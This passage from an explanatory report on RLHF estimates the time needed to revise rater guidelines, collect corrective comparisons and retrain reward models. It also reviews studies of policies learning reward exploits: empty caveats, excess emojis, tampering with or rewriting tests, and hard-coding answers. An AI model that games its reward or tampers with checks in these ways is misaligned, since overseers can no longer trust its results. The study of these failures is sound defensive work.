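Rules can also conflict. Sparrow's rule on medical advice requires it to suggest asking a doctor. A rater applying the new caveat rule could easily mark that suggestion as padding, since it would fit almost any medical answer. The developer has to say which rule takes priority, and may not discover the conflict until a pilot rater asks about it.

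The examples in the guidelines can also bias raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) mentions instruction bias, in which the instructions influence raters' judgements and can make a model look better than it is. If every example of a good caveat contains a number, raters may learn to look for numbers.

During the pilot, the developer could ask a few people to write responses that follow the new rule literally but are worse for the reader. If raters prefer those responses, the rule needs more work. Sparrow's raters did a related task, in which they saw one rule and tried to make the model break it. Testing the new rule this way might add a day to the revision (assumed), which is less time than it takes to discover the exploit in a trained model.

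### Retraining the raters

Raters won't necessarily apply new guidelines just because they've received them. OpenAI's 2020 raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the real work, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could keep measuring agreement. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with individual raters by video call.

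Rater training for Sparrow was lighter. Raters did five to ten practice tasks and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. Glaese and colleagues also tested them on questions with clear answers, and used data only from those who got at least 75% right. A tutorial this short would probably suit a developer changing one rule for raters who already know the others. In the project on summarising books, a second rater often reviewed the first one's work in detail and the first could reply. This is slower but may reveal misunderstandings that a test would miss.

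The recheck should look for unintended changes in raters' choices as well as intended ones. OpenAI guarded against drift, a gradual change in raters' standards, by including the same kind of comparison in most batches and tracking how often raters preferred each side. A developer could do this with two fixed sets of pairs, one where the responses differ in empty caveats and raters' choices should flip, and one without caveats where their choices should stay about the same. If choices in the second set change, raters have probably read more into the new rule than its author intended.

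### Hours of work and weeks of waiting

None of these descriptions of rater training gives the number of days any step took, so the figures below are assumptions. They are for a change to one rule, with three experts, ten pilot raters, a pool of 200 raters and about five minutes per comparison. In the quick case, the developer has raters on call and nobody else to consult. In the slow case, the developer works through a contractor and needs other departments to approve the wording.

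| Step | Hours of work (assumed) | Quick case (assumed) | Slow case (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling test | 50 | 1 working day | 1 week |
| Drafting the rule and examples | 15 | 1 working day | 1 week |
| Labelling the reference set | 40 | 1 working day | 1 week |
| Two rounds of piloting and revision | 170 | 2 working days | 2 weeks |
| Approvals and agreement with the contractor | 10 | same day | 3 weeks |
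| Training and rechecking the pool | 600 | 2 working days | 2 weeks |
| Total | 885 | 7 working days | 10 weeks |

Training the raters takes about two-thirds of the working hours but only a fifth of the calendar time in the slow case, because all 200 can do their three hours of training in the same week. Drafting and approvals together take 25 hours of work but up to four weeks, and hiring more raters would not shorten that time.

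Some of the delay is justified. DeepMind consulted an in-house legal expert on the wording of Sparrow's rules about medical, legal and financial advice, and an independent committee reviewed the ethics of the study. To protect raters, Glaese and colleagues started with strict limits on how many harmful examples each person could see. They ran pilots with 20 and then 100 raters, and raised the limits only if raters did not report being affected. A rule about threats or sexual content would need this kind of care, which a rule about caveats rarely would.

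Contractors add more delays. In the contracts Lambert describes, data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. If a pilot has to fit this schedule, each round takes a week even when the raters need only a day. Developers have to book specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and may not be able to postpone the work if a revision runs late. Lambert is writing about buying new data, though, and raters who already work for the developer and have only one rule to learn should need less calibration.

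A revision can go faster than the quick case if the developer skips the checks. OpenAI's researchers could presumably have announced a new rule in their chat room with raters within an hour, but they would not have known how many raters had understood it.

We can check the slow case against Google's guidelines for search raters, because their revisions have public dates. These raters judge search results to help Google evaluate changes to its search engine. Their ratings do not directly affect rankings or train a chatbot, but revising the guidelines is similar work. According to Google, more than 10,000 raters use a document over 170 pages long, and the company revises it when it finds a fault in Search or a concept that raters struggle with. It tests the changes before adopting them.

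In December 2016, Google saw Holocaust denial pages in its search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Algorithms Now Target Offensive, Upsetting, Inaccurate & Hateful Results* (2017) reports that Google released revised guidelines on how to flag offensive and inaccurate pages on 14 March 2017. The gap was ten to fifteen weeks, depending on the day in December (calculated). Drafting may have taken only part of that time, and raters may have had the new version before the public did. Still, the slow case of ten weeks does not look too pessimistic for a company of Google's size.

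The dates of other revisions are less informative. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) lists four revisions between December 2022 and January 2025, spaced 110 to 336 days apart (calculated). These gaps depend mostly on how often Google thought a revision worthwhile. Some revisions were also minor. Google (2023) said its November 2023 version, which simplified a rating scale and removed outdated examples, made no major changes. The public record is incomplete too, since Google often changed the document without publishing the new version, according to its *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015).

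Rewriting the guidelines to fix a rater blind spot probably takes one to eight weeks, and retraining the raters two working days to two weeks (both ranges are assumptions). The upper end would be higher if a revision needed several rounds of approval. OpenAI claims that GPT-4 cut the cycle for revising content policies from months to hours, which also implies that the process can take months when people do it.

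### Comparisons made under the old rule

Once the raters have learned the new rule, the developer has two sets of comparisons that reward opposite things. Consider only pairs that differ in an empty caveat. Suppose raters used to prefer the caveat 73% of the time, which made it worth about one point of reward, and now prefer it 20% of the time. If the developer adds 1,000 new comparisons to 9,000 old ones, the caveat still wins 67.7% of them:

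(9,000 × 0.73 + 1,000 × 0.20) / 10,000 = 0.677

A reward model that fits this mixture gives the caveat a bonus of about 0.74 points. The policy still gains by adding empty caveats, even though the raters have completely changed their minds. The developer would need about 6,900 new comparisons to bring the bonus down to zero, and more to make it negative.

In its 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI trained each reward model on all the labels it had collected so far, and found that filtering them generally made the reward model less accurate. Even labels from less confident raters were worth keeping. But those raters' mistakes probably went in different directions and partly cancelled out, whereas votes under the old caveat rule all push the reward model in the same direction.

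If the developer records which version of the guidelines each comparison follows, it can remove or relabel only the pairs in which caveats might have affected the choice and keep the rest. Recording the version on which the rater last passed a test is safer than recording only the date, because some raters learn a new rule later than others. The categories can also change. During the work on InstructGPT, OpenAI changed the list of questions that raters answered about each prompt, so some prompts have no answers to the later questions.

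Sparrow's design would limit the damage in another way. Raters judged whether a conversation broke one particular rule, and the reward model for rules takes the text of that rule as input along with the conversation. If DeepMind reworded one rule, the labels for the other 22 would still be valid. The old labels would still be correct for the old wording, so the developer could leave them in the data and stop using the old wording in the reward. This works only for judgements about specific rules. Sparrow's raters also chose the response they liked best overall, and those choices could still reflect a general preference for cautious answers, however the rules were worded.

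## How long does it take to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model?

Once raters have learned the new rule, they need pairs of responses to apply it to. The developer could ask them to rejudge the thousands of pairs it already has from earlier rounds. That would save the work of sampling new ones, but the old pairs may contain few examples of the exploit.

### Why the pairs should come from the current policy

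A comparison helps the reward model learn about empty caveats only if one response has them and the other doesn't. If a share p of the policy's responses have them, and the two responses in a pair are independent, the share of pairs that differ is 2p(1 − p). If an old version of the policy added empty caveats to 1% of its responses, about 99 of 5,000 pairs sampled from it would differ. At onset, when half the responses have them, about 2,500 of 5,000 pairs would differ.

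On-policy pairs become less useful again if the developer waits too long. Once 99% of responses have empty caveats, only about 99 pairs in 5,000 contain one response with an empty caveat and one without, and raters spend most of their time choosing between two padded answers. The developer then has to pair the policy's response with one from an older checkpoint, or with a copy edited to remove the caveat.

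Developers already collect comparisons using responses from more than one version of a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says Anthropic gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied. Meta took the two responses in each pair from different variants of its model, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

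A reward model can go out of date within weeks. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a new reward model as each batch of comparisons came in, and also tested the older reward models on the newer batches. These are the results for raters who judged the end of an existing conversation:

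| New batch | Accuracy of the previous reward model | Accuracy after retraining with the new batch |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| 18 November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| 29 December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% |

When raters chatted with the characters live, the previous reward model scored between 50.3% and 54.6%, hardly better than the 50% that guessing would score. The prompts and the product were changing too, so the change in the policy probably explains only part of the drop.

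Training can move a policy far from its starting point. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement from Anthropic's project in which responses became, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely as they were under the original model. A 200-token response becomes that much more likely if each token becomes about 13% more likely (calculated).

Anthropic also checked that the benefit of fresh comparisons doesn't come only from having more data. It trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of an early model's responses, and another using the same number of comparisons, split evenly between the early model, a version that chose the best of several responses, and recent policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

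Fresh pairs seem to matter less for simple questions of style. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI trained a model to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive way. It did about as well with 5,000 judgements of the original model's responses as with 5,000 collected during training. For summaries, collecting judgements during training was important. Empty caveats are partly a matter of style, but a rater has to understand the answer to tell them from useful ones, so fresh pairs probably matter more for caveats than for story style, but less than for summaries.

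### How long the labelling takes

The same experiments suggest that 5,000 comparisons is a plausible size for a corrective batch. OpenAI's story models did no better with 20,000 judgements than with 5,000, and got worse only with fewer than 5,000. The raters chose among four short continuations, so this is only a rough guide to how many comparisons of longer responses a developer would need.

The labelling time is:

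working days = (comparisons × labels per comparison × minutes per label / 60) / rater-hours per day

Collecting 5,000 comparisons at five minutes each takes about 417 rater-hours. Fifty raters working six productive hours a day would finish in 1.4 days. All 200 raters from the earlier example would finish in about a third of a day.

If two raters judge every pair, the 50 raters need 2.8 days. In 2019, OpenAI used fewer labels by assigning five raters to each of 5% of the questions and one to each of the rest. That averages 1.2 labels per comparison and would take 1.7 days here (calculated).

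Extra labels seem more useful for testing the reward model than for training it. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair, then trained one reward model on all three labels and another on one label chosen at random. On pairs where all three raters agreed, the reward models were right 70.6% and 71.0% of the time, so the extra labels brought no visible benefit in training. An untrained baseline scored 66.8% on those pairs. On test pairs with a single label, the baseline and the trained models all scored about 59–60%, so a developer could hardly have told from those pairs whether training had worked. The raters judged how engaging each response was, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual questions may need stricter agreement.

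A developer could therefore collect one label for each of the 5,000 training pairs and three for each of 500 test pairs. Fifty raters could produce these 6,500 labels in 1.8 days.

Before labelling, someone has to choose prompts, sample responses and remove unsuitable ones. Nie and colleagues removed conversations that raised privacy or safety concerns, then thinned out near-duplicates. They also filtered pairs by how much the two responses differed in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to favour those features. A developer trying to correct an emoji exploit would have to relax that filter, because it removes the pairs that show raters' new preference.

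The two cases below assume 50 raters, with one label per comparison in the quick case and two in the slow one. In the slow case, an outside company both starts new work and delivers results once a week.

| Stage | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and filtering pairs (assumed) | 0.5 working days | 2 working days |
| Waiting for raters to become available (assumed) | none | 5 working days |
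| Labelling (calculated) | 1.4 working days | 2.8 working days |
| Quality checks and relabelling (assumed) | 0.5 working days | 2 working days |
| Waiting for delivery (assumed) | none | 5 working days |
| Total | 2.4 working days | 16.8 working days |

Labelling takes more than half the time in the quick case but only a sixth in the slow one. Doubling the number of raters would save 0.7 days in the quick case, nearly a third of the total, and 1.4 days out of nearly 17 in the slow case.

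Labelling takes most of the time only when the batch is large. In the quick case, the 50 raters label 3,600 comparisons a day and everything else takes one day, so the batch would have to exceed 3,600. In the slow case, they label 1,800 a day and everything else takes 14 days, so the batch would have to exceed about 25,000. A developer in the slow case should first try to eliminate the two weekly waits, perhaps by booking raters while the guidelines are still in draft and asking for daily deliveries.

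### How often new batches have arrived

The earliest of these projects, OpenAI's in 2019, had the shortest waits. OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and kept at least 1,000 questions queued for raters while the policy trained. If labels fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up.

In 2022, Anthropic updated its policies roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of their responses, or about 4,400 a week (calculated). At that rate, collecting the corrective batch of 5,000 described above would take slightly more than a week.

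Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2. It gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in what Lambert counts as 14 batches, an average of about 101,000 per batch (calculated). At five minutes per comparison, a batch of that size would occupy about 280 raters for a full week. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy with reinforcement learning, so it did not train a new version after every batch.

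Later reports tend to give the number of rounds but not their dates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons. The newsletter Interconnects reports four for Nvidia's Nemotron and suggests that developers work in rounds mostly for practical reasons, since annotation companies deliver data that way and small training runs let developers check progress before spending more.

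In the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, teams hope to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert also warns that comparisons can go stale if the developer's training system isn't ready for them.

In a recent example, Nie and colleagues tested their reward models for Meta's character models on four batches spaced 25, 31 and 41 days apart (calculated), a much slower pace than weekly. Each release also went through a week-long A/B test.

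Meta made something close to a full guideline revision in the same project. The share of responses with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12. Active users engaged 18.2% more in version 11's A/B test, so the emojis may not have looked like a problem at first. With version 12, that measure fell by 2.9%, and Meta decided the emojis had become excessive. It changed the raters' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use returned to more moderate levels over versions 13 to 15.

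Nie and colleagues don't date each version, but Meta released eight between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. At that average rate, the first and last corrected versions probably came about one and three months after version 12. These times cover the whole cycle, including policy training and release. We also can't tell from them how much the new guidelines contributed, because Meta changed the data at the same time.

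### How long the reward model takes to train

None of these companies reports how many hours its reward models took to train. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues gives an upper limit for very small models. Four rounds of sampling, labelling by another model, reward-model training and reinforcement learning took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. Each round therefore averaged less than nine hours, only part of which was spent training the reward model.

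The training time for a large reward model can be estimated from the computation required. A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the reward model has 70 billion parameters, like the largest Llama 2, and the dataset has 1.4 million comparisons, like Meta's. Each example averages about 800 tokens, and the model processes it twice, once with each response, so a comparison comes to about 1,600 tokens. One pass through the data then takes about 9.5 × 10^20 operations. If each processor sustains 125 trillion operations per second, which is realistic for an A100, training takes about 2,100 processor-hours by this estimate, or a little over eight hours on 256 processors.

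Reward models are usually trained with a single pass over the data. Meta found that training for longer could make the reward model fit its training data too closely, and Dong and colleagues also used one pass for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. One pass over the 5,000 new comparisons would take less than two minutes on the same 256 processors, but these projects generally trained a new reward model on the old and new data together instead of updating the old one.

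The developer may need to train the reward model several times. Meta ran extensive experiments before settling on the data mixtures for its Llama 2 reward models. With enough processors, the developer can do the training runs in parallel, but someone still has to compare the results. At a minimum, they should check that the new reward model prefers the plain answers in the reference set and has not become worse in other respects. A short trial run of reinforcement learning would also show whether the policy immediately finds another way to exploit the reward model. Training and checks might take one working day in the quick case and five in the slow one (both figures are assumptions).

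### How a large old dataset dilutes a small correction

Old votes for empty caveats can outweigh new votes against them, as in the earlier example of 9,000 old comparisons and 1,000 new ones. In a full dataset, the only comparisons that matter here are those where just one response has an empty caveat, since the others don't show whether raters favor it.

Suppose the developer has 500,000 old comparisons. In 10,000 of them, only one response has an empty caveat, and raters chose that response 73% of the time. The developer adds 5,000 new comparisons. When only one response in a new comparison has an empty caveat, raters choose it 20% of the time. As before, the bonus is the extra reward, in points, for an empty caveat.

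| How the developer makes the new pairs | New pairs that differ | Votes for the caveat, old and new combined | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples both responses from a policy that adds caveats 99% of the time | 99 | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Samples both responses from a policy that adds caveats half the time | 2,500 | 62.4% | 0.51 |
| Edits one response in each pair to remove the caveat | 5,000 | 55.3% | 0.21 |

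In each case, the new comparisons make up only 1% of the dataset and take raters the same effort. The last method removes about four-fifths of the bonus, while the first removes almost none of it.

None of the three cases makes the bonus negative, so the policy would still gain by adding empty caveats. The developer could give the new pairs more weight in training. In the second case, a weight of slightly more than three would bring the bonus to zero. In the first, the weight would have to be about 77, and the reward model might then learn the quirks of 99 particular pairs.

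A higher weight can make the reward model worse at other things, though large models seem to be less affected. Anthropic tried giving its comparisons about harmful requests up to ten times their normal weight. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflicted so much that a reward model trained on only one kind did far worse than guessing on the other. A change to a single rule about caveats should therefore be less disruptive.

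Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English responses even when the user wrote in Hindi. To correct this, they collected extra comparisons and also trained the policy on examples drawn from its failures. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. That drop cannot be credited to the extra comparisons alone, and Nie and colleagues do not say how many they needed.

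They also attribute the steady improvement of their reward models to keeping the guidelines almost unchanged, so that new batches did not contradict old ones. Revising the guidelines gives up some of that benefit. Relabelling all 10,000 old pairs at five minutes each would take the 50 raters 2.8 days, and is probably better than trying to collect enough new pairs to outweigh the old ones.

Another option is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which bypasses the reward model and uses comparisons to adjust the policy itself. Meta trained Llama 3's reward models on all its comparisons but used only the latest batches for DPO, which avoids most of the dilution of new comparisons by old ones. Nie and colleagues used DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems. They ran reinforcement learning afterwards, so the policy could presumably relearn the fault if the reward still favoured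 it.

### Whether one corrected round is enough

Wolf and colleagues simulated a developer who keeps collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of human raters. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

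They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | the newest; all of them; an equal sample from each round, with the total kept constant | all of them worked best |
| Which reward to use | the newest reward model; the average score of all models so far; the lowest score from any of them; one model with averaged weights | little difference between the newest and the averages when the models were small |
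| Where the policy starts | the original model; the latest policy; a blend of earlier ones | the original model was the most reliable |

After one round, the policy could still exploit the reward model badly. Its score from the 7-billion-parameter judge fell below zero when it drifted about 200 from the original, on the logarithmic scale where the Anthropic figure above is 25. Drift that large means these policies were under unusually heavy pressure. By the fourth round, the judge's score stayed positive even at that drift with all three ways of choosing comparisons.

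Each round helped less than the one before, and for most methods the gains became small after the third. The average scores from the two reward models moved closer together, but at high drift their distributions still differed. An average can therefore seem fine while the reward model overrates a small share of responses, and reinforcement learning tends to push the policy toward those responses.

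Increasing the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters changed some of the results. Taking the average or lowest score from all rounds now came close to the results of training on all the comparisons. The blended starting point also gave better results, but it did not fix the worst runs. When each round started from the latest policy, the policy's average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been retrained.

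One round of corrected comparisons is therefore unlikely to fix a reward-model error, because the new comparisons cover what the policy does now, and further training moves it towards responses that nobody has judged. A real developer might need fewer rounds than the simulation, because its reward model would be far larger and the developer would probably stop training earlier. But it might also need more, because human raters are less consistent than a single model.

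The advice to keep all the comparisons does not carry over to rater blind spots, because the simulated judge never changed its standard.

A corrected reward may also have to penalise the exploit, not just stop rewarding it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not directly raise the reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 RL steps. They think the policy was copying emojis from earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. The reward model may also have favoured an enthusiastic style that tends to come with emojis. A developer who made the reward neutral about caveats could likewise still see them increase.

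On the assumptions above, each further round of collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model would add about three and a half working days to the correction time in the quick case and more than four weeks in the slow one. These figures exclude the time to retrain the policy.

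## How quickly does a policy find and spread a new exploit?

A slow correction matters more when an exploit spreads quickly. Researchers have measured this speed mostly in coding tasks, where a program can check which responses cheat, and much less in tasks that people judge.

### How one lucky rollout spreads

Reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. Most of the experiments described here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses, often 16. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely.

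Suppose the policy generates sixteen responses to a programming problem it can't solve. Fifteen fail, and one passes by tampering with the tests. That response gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26 (calculated), so the update pushes the policy strongly towards tampering. If eight of the fifteen had solved the problem honestly, nine responses would share the top reward, and each would have an advantage of only 0.88. The push towards tampering would be less than a quarter as strong, and the total push towards honest solutions would be eight times as large as the push towards tampering. If all sixteen pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

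A policy has to sample an exploit before the exploit can spread. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, used a model with 4 billion parameters that tampered or tried to in only 0.09% of responses before training. They sampled 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step. At that rate, about 21% of early steps would contain any tampering, compared with about 60% if they had sampled 64 responses per prompt (both figures are calculated). The learning rate, which scales each update, then affects how much the policy changes when the exploit appears.

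In these runs, the model found the exploit and was using it regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training at step 200, it tried to tamper in nearly all its responses, including some that solved the problem correctly.

### Starting frequency

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly tests the effect of starting frequency. The company, which sells AI training services, had a 1-billion-parameter model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. It ran a separate test for each of six words, with 128 stories per step.

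| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Expected number in the first batch (calculated) | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

For "midnight" and "forgotten", the odds of the word appearing doubled about every three steps (calculated). At that pace "copper" would have taken 25 steps and "Tuesday" 28, but both took much longer, probably because about two-thirds of the first batches contained no story with "copper", so there was nothing to reinforce. The slowdown begins at a frequency of about 1%, or about one story per batch. If this explanation is right, a developer that samples thousands of responses per step would find much rarer exploits without the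 same delay.

The lowest frequencies are rough estimates. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of stories out of 640, which suggests that Prime Intellect sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. But the test shows that starting out rare does little to stop an exploit from spreading. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising.

Once an exploit starts to spread, there is little time to react. In related tests, the share of the word "silver" rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps.

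For many approval exploits, the policy would not need a slow search to find a first example, because it has habits such as hedging and flattery before training. These exploits probably start out more like "forgotten" than "Tuesday". If half the responses have the fault before training, onset comes at the first step and exploit time is effectively zero.

### Competition from honest success

The "silver" tests also varied how the model could earn reward honestly. It had to write a short text that met several formal requirements, such as a set number of sentences. When it earned task reward only for meeting all of them, which it almost never did, half its responses contained "silver" by step 38. When it got partial credit for each of seven requirements, that took 77 steps. When the task had only the easiest requirement, which the model met from the start, "silver" spread only slightly slower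 than in the all-or-nothing test, reaching half of responses by step 47.

Prime Intellect also tried forbidding any word with the letter "v", which rules out "silver". This made the exploit spread faster, because the model could no longer score well on the visible task and could gain only the hidden reward. Revising rater guidelines might have a similar effect if it made honest approval much harder to earn but left some other exploit untouched.

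*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* follows up *Steering RL Training* with another study of test tampering. It compares training the same model on problems of different difficulty, with ten runs each. The model could initially solve 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. With no monitor, all the runs on hard problems ended up hacking, compared with 60% of those on easy problems. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking also came about 70 steps later on the easy set.

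To test whether the easy problems might only have delayed the exploit, the researchers extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps. Rates of hacking barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that any exploit with a non-zero chance eventually takes over, though there were only ten runs and the learning rate shrinks towards the end of a run. A policy that learns honest solutions first may have little more reward to gain from the exploit.

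### Predicting onset with SimHack

This comparison uses the definition of onset from Deng and colleagues, who recorded 325 runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentions that a function will test the solution, and the model can write its own version of that function, which the training system then accepts. In the other 20, the prompt shows a few example tests, and the model can hard-code their answers instead of solving the problem. Code earns 3 points for passing either the full tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes, plus half a point for compiling.

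Some policies that hacked more often at first took longer to reach onset than policies that rarely hacked. Onset also shifted when the researchers kept the same starting policy but changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per prompt. More rollouts could make onset earlier. Putting easy problems first could also do so, perhaps because the hard problems then came together at the end, when few honest solutions competed with the exploit.

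This need not conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that easy problems protect against hacking. They replaced hard problems with easy ones, whereas the easy-first order kept all the hard problems and only postponed them.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts onset without training the policy in question. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws imaginary responses from these probabilities, works out which ones the reward would favour and updates the probabilities for every problem. In simplified form:

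new probabilities ∝ a × old probabilities + b

Here a and b depend on the responses the policy has just sampled. The first term strengthens or weakens tendencies that a problem already has, and b adds new ones, so a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. SimHack learns these effects from a few real runs. Chance affects which exploits the policy samples, so repeating the simulation gives a range of steps at which hacking begins.

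The researchers also used b to find the problems from which hacking spreads most. The top-ranked problem asks how many ways a grid can be coloured. The response they show returns a fixed number for three particular grids and zero for all others. In runs with this loophole, ordinary wrong answers that passed the examples were common at first and such hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over.

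Deng and colleagues tested SimHack by fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicting onset for the larger one under eight training recipes. They then compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five of the ten real runs to predict the median of the other five, the prediction was off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between identical runs.

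The 11.3% average error makes SimHack look slightly more accurate than it is. Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Runs that never reach onset count as reaching it at the last step, so probably none of these runs reached it and there was no real onset to predict. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs (calculated).

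Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four of the problem orders they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, the model took 96.6% more steps on average to reach onset with these orders than with four ordinary ones. It also wrote slightly more correct code before onset. The delay may be longer if some runs with the chosen orders never reached onset.

### A policy that has already seen the exploit

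Models can also learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave eight open models an arithmetic game in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives and returns two files, one for its answer and one with the test, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. When trained from their ordinary starting points, only two of the eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game.

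The researchers then primed those six with 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% (about 187, calculated) that passed by cheating. The primed models that picked up the exploit did so within 100 steps, and two of them peaked at cheating rates of 80–90% during training. Three others never reached onset. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

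Three small models were each tested with sets of 2,000 examples in which cheating examples had replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest ones. All three began hacking later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time with every set, so for this model the share affected only how quickly it reached that level.

Priming also affected which exploit the models used. One primed model rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while a model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target. Cheating could also spread to other tasks. After training on the game, the primed Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests in a separate set of programming problems, up from 3%.

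So if a developer reuses one policy's responses as examples for the next, as OpenAI did with the goblins, the next policy may reach onset much sooner than the first.

Exploits do not always spread this easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack them "very slowly" unless told to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry the habit from one problem to the next. In SimHack's runs, the same trick worked on every problem, so each success could help with all the others. Flattery and empty caveats are more like SimHack's loopholes because they would also work on many kinds of prompt.

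### From steps to hours

Deng and colleagues report computing time for each group of runs, so we can calculate the average time per step. The 4-billion-parameter runs with the test-function loophole used about 5,400 GPU-hours, on four Nvidia A100 processors at a time, for 21,225 steps:

5,400 / 4 / 21,225 = 0.0636 hours, or about 3.8 minutes per step

The smaller model took about 50 seconds per step. These averages include runs with up to four times the usual number of rollouts, so an ordinary step was probably faster. In *Steering RL Training*, a model of the same size with nearly the same settings took three hours for 200 steps on four newer H200 processors, or 54 seconds per step.

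| Experiment | Time per step (calculated) | Steps | Wall-clock time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, "copper", 1 billion parameters | about 18 seconds | 45, to onset | about 14 minutes |
| *Steering RL Training*, 4 billion | 54 seconds | 80–100, to regular hacking | 1.2–1.5 hours |
| Deng and colleagues, 4 billion | 3.8 minutes | 193, average length of a run | 12 hours |
| Khalifa and colleagues, up to 8 billion | at most 7.7 minutes | 100, by which primed models had begun hacking | at most 13 hours |

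The last two rows give upper limits, not measured exploit times. A typical run by Deng and colleagues lasted about 12 hours, so any exploit in such a run began within that time. Khalifa and colleagues say no experiment took more than 60 hours on their two A40 processors. Their description implies about 470 to 625 steps per run, and the table uses the lower number. The first row assumes that Prime Intellect's figure of 30 minutes refers to a full run of 100 steps.

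The policies in these experiments took between 15 minutes and half a day to learn an exploit, on hardware that a small research group can rent. A developer with more processors could run the same steps faster, but would more likely use the extra processors to train a larger model on longer tasks.

### An older measure of over-optimisation

Earlier research on reward models tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not how many steps it had taken. The usual measure is KL divergence. To calculate it, one samples responses from the current policy, divides each response's current probability by its probability under the original policy, takes the logarithm and averages the results:

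KL = average of ln(current probability / original probability)

It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The distance of 25 that Anthropic measured in 2022 is on this scale.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one, which they treated as the true reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward followed this curve, measured from its starting value:

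true reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. At first the true reward rises, because the small model's scores roughly match what is good. Later the second term outweighs the gain. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. The formula implies that, for any positive α and β, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

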